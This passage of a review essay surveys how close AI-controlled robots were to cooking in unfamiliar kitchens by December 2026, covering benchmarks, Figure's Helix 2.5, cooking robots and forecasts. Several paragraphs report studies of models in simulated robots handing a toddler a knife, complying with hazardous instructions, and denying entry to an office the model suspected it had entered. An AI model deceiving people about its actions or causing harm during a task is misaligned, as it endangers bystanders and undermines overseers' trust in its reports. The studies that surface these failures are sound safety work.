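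All three mistakes were about where something was or what it was. Philh's hands worked well, so better hands would not have prevented any of them, and in this trial at least, the body was not the only obstacle. But this was one trial in one flat, with a model that several commenters considered weak at vision. Claude saw only still photos, whereas a person walking down the hallway would have noticed the kitchen door. Philh helped it more than the rules allowed and took a break of a few days in the middle, during which things in the kitchen moved. Nobody tested how well a person would do from the same photos.

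Other people's attempts suggest that the result depended heavily on the model. One commenter repeated the test with Gemini 3 Pro in a smaller, tidier apartment and reported no real mistakes. Another later made coffee in six minutes by following GPT-5.5's directions. In someone else's test, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed badly, and one of them kept pointing to the wrong button and suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken. The kitchens differed, so these results don't rank the models fairly, but they do show that by 2026 some models could see and plan well enough to direct a person in making coffee, a much simpler task than cooking dinner.

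In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues tried to separate intelligence from robotics more systematically by testing language models that controlled a robot without an underlying vision-language-action model. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with multi-step spatial planning and understanding people, and extra training for work with robots didn't raise their scores.

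In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested another way of separating reasoning from robot control. They put the five latest publicly available Claude models through six everyday scenarios twice, once as written hypotheticals and once in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals but did much worse when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

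Poor dexterity can't explain the knife case, because the robot succeeded in delivering the knife. A likelier explanation is that a written scenario tells the model who is in the room and what they are holding, while a robot has to work this out from its cameras. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. Poor perception can't fully explain the office case, though, because a model that denies having been somewhere it suspects it has been is also being dishonest. The researchers built the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things. For the cooking test, however, the results mean that a model's good answers about kitchen safety are weak evidence that it will be safe in a kitchen.

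Three other studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest the same thing. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that models that refuse a dangerous request in text don't always refuse it when they control a robot, though the samples were small and each task had only one wording. *SayDo* (2026) tested six models on eleven simulated tasks to look for safety failures that text tests miss. *Inspect Robots* gave six models control of a two-armed robot and told them to do things any competent cook would question, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. No model refused any of these three instructions more than 5% of the time.

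Some failures look like a problem with handling objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models steered a simulated humanoid through ten tasks. After five practice runs per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written, each model faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 runs. It played every tune correctly on a toy piano, and every model could walk the robot to its destination. But in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none ended a run with any laundry in the washing machine. Models this capable surely know where a plate goes, so either the robot's three-fingered hands were inadequate or the models were bad at steering them. A human operator's score with the same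 simulated hands would help to show which.

How much of a failure is due to the robot's body also depends on how much of the movement the model has to control. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* has given models controls at several levels. At the lowest, the model sets the force of each motor, and at the highest, it gives general instructions to a separate network trained to coordinate the joints. Human cooks don't consciously decide how hard each muscle should pull, so a test of general intelligence can fairly leave joint coordination to a trained controller. The model would still have to find the pan, recognize which burner the pan is on, and notice a toddler in the kitchen.

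## How close robots were by December 2026

By December 2026, some robots could do simple chores in homes that were new to them, and others could cook a dish or two in kitchens that people had set up for them. Nobody had publicly shown a robot making real food in an unfamiliar kitchen without human help, as the cook task requires.

### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Most robots that do household chores run on a vision-language-action model. Training usually starts with a network that has learned from images and text on the web and can therefore tell a colander from a saucepan. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images and instructions with the movements that followed. The network learns to predict those movements, and in a real kitchen its predictions become commands to the robot's motors.

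To do well in a hundred kitchens, a network has to learn what mugs look like and where people tend to keep them. If it is trained in only one kitchen, it can do well there by learning that the mugs are always to the left of the sink, which doesn't help in other kitchens.

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested how much this variety matters by training versions of its π0.5 model on data from different numbers of homes. Performance in new homes rose steadily with the number of training homes. After about 100, the model did almost as well as one trained on data from the test homes. The company also tried leaving out parts of the training data. When testers asked the robot to put unfamiliar kinds of objects in a drawer, the model trained on all the data succeeded 94% of the time. The success rate fell to 74% without web data and to 31% without recordings from stationary robots in many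 other homes.

In homes they hadn't been in before, robots running π0.5 put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and made beds, though not always on the first try. Physical Intelligence designed the model to work in unfamiliar places, not to learn new skills or be highly dexterous. The model's success rates are averages over the steps of a job, so they include partly finished jobs and look better than they would to a householder who wants the whole job done.

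Figure graded its robot more strictly. In September 2026 it announced Helix 2.5, a model that had controlled a humanoid in the 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot attempted three chores 140 times each, and Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed Korean account of Figure's report, gives the counts:

| Chore | What counted as success | Without pretraining on human behavior | With it |
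|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

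The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore. A neatly folded towel that missed the basket counted as a failure. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. The robot had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. A cooking test could use very similar rules.

The 40% success rate at tidying toys is also more impressive than it sounds because the scoring was strict. If the robot had the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, that chance was about 94%. At the same rate per step, a robot that couldn't correct its mistakes would complete a forty-step stew only about 7% of the time, and most steps in a stew are harder than putting a toy in a basket.

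Figure called these results "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robot, although the chores were not. According to Park, the company collected no data in the 30 homes and bought the test toys, towels and bedding separately. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these items appeared in the training data for the chores. The robot used whatever sofas and beds it found. Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each chore on data from other places, and it used each version unchanged in all 30 homes.

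Before this training, the model had learned only from Index, Figure's dataset of people doing ordinary activities. Figure compared it with a model that had the same design and training on the chores but had not been trained on Index, so the jump from 8% to 56% is good evidence that a robot can learn from watching people. Ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that none of the tested chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data. It also reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of Figure's previous model, Helix 02, with half as much training data for the chores, although Helix 02 had worked at a single site where Figure had collected data in advance.

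This matters for cooking because recording people is much cheaper than recording robots. Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房* cites Figure as saying that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. If even a small share of that is people making dinner, Figure could soon have far more recordings of cooking than anyone could gather by steering robots around kitchens. But Figure hasn't shown that chopping and frying transfer from people to robots as well as folding does.

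Three days after the announcement, GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law* (2026) reported that some others in the industry thought the model did not generalize at all. Figure's results contradict this for new homes and new towels. Their doubts are better founded for new chores, since Figure tested only the three it had trained for. The four hours of footage that Adcock posted from the homes can show only some of the 420 trials at normal speed. It would allow just 34 seconds per trial, and in one demonstration that Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了* (2026) describes, folding four towels took more than five minutes.

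In the same month, Huh and colleagues' HomeBody system controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid without a vision-language-action model. Instead, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT Astra chose the robot's actions from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The robot first explored the unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra turned what it recorded into a three-dimensional copy of the room to keep track of things that were out of sight. When someone asked for their medicine, which was in a closed drawer, the system used its stored images to find the drawer and had the robot fetch the medicine.

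A visiting cook does much the same on arrival, opening cupboards and remembering what is in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed to do this in philh's coffee test nine months earlier, when it never looked around the whole kitchen. But HomeBody's library has no skill for cutting, stirring or pouring, and two errands in one kitchen don't show how often the system would succeed. The robot may also be too slow to find a spatula before food on the stove burns. Huh and colleagues play part of their video of it reaching into a drawer at fourteen times normal speed.

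Simulators allow tests in far more kitchens than a company could rent, but the scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites two results from a Stanford report. By early 2026 the best method averaged 89.4% on RLBench, a set of controlled simulated tasks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which uses 1,000 realistic household activities and is much closer to cooking a meal, the best team fully completed just 12.4%.

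### Cooking

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed household robots for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026 and put cooking simple meals in the lowest of five categories, "early research stage." Robots had shown only fragments of the task and hadn't proved the core skills even in controlled settings. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were two categories higher.

In their version of the task, a robot has to make a pasta dish, a salad and a simple sandwich such as a BLT, including the peeling and chopping. It must also learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, such as carbonara once it can make spaghetti bolognese. In other ways, the task is less demanding than Barnett's criteria on Metaculus. The robot need not be as reliable as an average person or work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the pasta is acceptable unless it is badly overcooked.

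Rivière and Denain found robots that had made a peanut butter sandwich, an omelet and a pan of shrimp. The most practical was Zippy, a robot with arms that cooks meat on a griddle for professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars. Zippy adapts to the ingredient it is cooking, but in its demonstrations people had already peeled and cut everything. Apart from specialized machines like the Thermomix, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

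That last requirement accounts for part of the low rating, as Rivière and Denain acknowledge. Neither Marcus nor Barnett asks for it, and a company could meet Barnett's criteria by training its robot on each of twenty dishes separately. Even without that requirement, the robots wouldn't be competent cooks by any ordinary standard, because they have never made pasta or a salad and need somebody else to do the chopping.

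They say cooking lags behind other housework because kitchens vary enormously, the worst mistakes are dangerous, and timing makes many errors impossible to undo, whereas a robot can always refold a towel.

They consider robots fast enough already, because a householder can do something else while the robot works. Barnett is stricter and allows a robot at most 130% of the time a person would need. The sandwich took 250%, and Zippy, which works at about 60% of human speed, takes about 167%.

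Some robots already fail on fewer than 1% of attempts, but only at narrow jobs. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA-1, a model from DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Reliability drops quickly with more varied laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Cooking twenty dishes involves far more variation than folding laundry.

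The same pattern appears in the "Humanoid Olympic Games," a set of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson posted in September 2025 because he thought robots should be doing laundry and making meals instead of dancing. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the test within months. One silver-medal challenge is to cook a sunny-side-up egg and put it on a plate. But a robot can beat a challenge once without being able to do it reliably. Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate at around 52% on the Olympic tasks it attempted.

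Figure's Helix 02 did a longer kitchen task, though it didn't cook anything. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away in cabinets, then reloading the machine and starting it, in one continuous four-minute run without human intervention. Figure trained Helix 02 on data from the place where it would work, so the run is better evidence that a robot can carry out many steps in a row than that it could do so in a kitchen it hadn't been trained for.

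Demonstrations after Epoch AI's assessment covered some of what had been missing. GigaAI unveiled its SeeLight S1 on 20 May 2026 and put the first 100 robots into household testing. Shen and Du describe a breakfast in a model apartment of about 150 square meters, where one robot fetched and heated the food, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher while a second dealt with clothes. A company can rehearse in a model apartment as often as it likes. Because the chicken only needed warming, the demonstration showed much more about serving and clearing up than about cooking.

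*Chinese Companies Are Unleashing AI-Powered Robo-Chefs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Chinese companies exhibited several advanced cooking robots at the World Robotics Conference in Beijing in August. Exhibitors set up their own stands, so cooking well there is weak evidence that a robot could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In October, ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) covered a robot whose developer says it can chop vegetables. Chopping was one of the jobs people did for Zippy, so this would be progress if the robot can do it reliably with other people's knives.

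Tau Robotics came closest to cooking a whole meal. On 16 November its founder, Alexander Koch, posted a video of a humanoid unpacking the bags, preparing the ingredients, cooking and assembling a burger, and tidying up. The video was one continuous take, so no mistakes were cut from the middle, but there may have been failed attempts beforehand. Edwards does not say how many attempts there were or whether the robot had worked in that kitchen before. A remote operator also guided the AI, so nobody can tell from the burger how well the AI cooks by itself. Koch wrote, fairly modestly, that customers "might prompt our humanoids to cook for you soon."

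### Measured against Barnett's criteria

For each of Barnett's main requirements, a different robot comes closest:

| Requirement | Nearest result | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Three unseen kitchens | Helix 2.5 worked in 30 unseen homes | It did no cooking |
| Twenty non-trivial dishes | Tau Robotics' humanoid made one burger | A remote operator guided it |
| At most 1% failures | DYNA-1 failed on 0.6% of napkins | Napkins are all alike; Helix 2.5 failed at 44% of its chores |
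| At most 130% of a professional's time | Zippy takes about 167% | People had peeled and cut the ingredients |

The limit on failures looks like the hardest of these to meet. Helix 2.5 would have to cut its failure rate about 44-fold to reach 1%, even on chores with no heat, no blades and little time pressure. The number of dishes is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a company could stick to soups and stews and train its robot on recordings of people cooking them, much as Figure did for towels.

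### Forecasts

In September 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was a 26% chance that a robot would meet Barnett's criteria before 2030. The mean of the 302 forecasts was 33.5%, which suggests that a minority of forecasters thought success much more likely than the rest did.

Helix 2.5 and HomeBody, which came a year later, are a reason to raise that estimate. Wozniak and Marcus both stressed how hard it would be for a machine to cope with an unfamiliar house, and robots can now do some useful work in such houses. But there is also reason to lower the estimate, because only about 37 months remained in December 2026 and no company had yet shown a robot cooking a single non-trivial dish unaided in a kitchen it had never seen.

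Experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption of home humanoids to take years. That timeline matters less here because Barnett requires only a demonstration, which a company could stage long before it had a robot worth selling. A chance of about one in four therefore still seems fair for Barnett's criteria, which allow a week of preparation in each kitchen and don't specify how the kitchens are chosen. The chance must be lower for the task as Marcus worded it, since a robot would have to cook in randomly chosen kitchens day after day.
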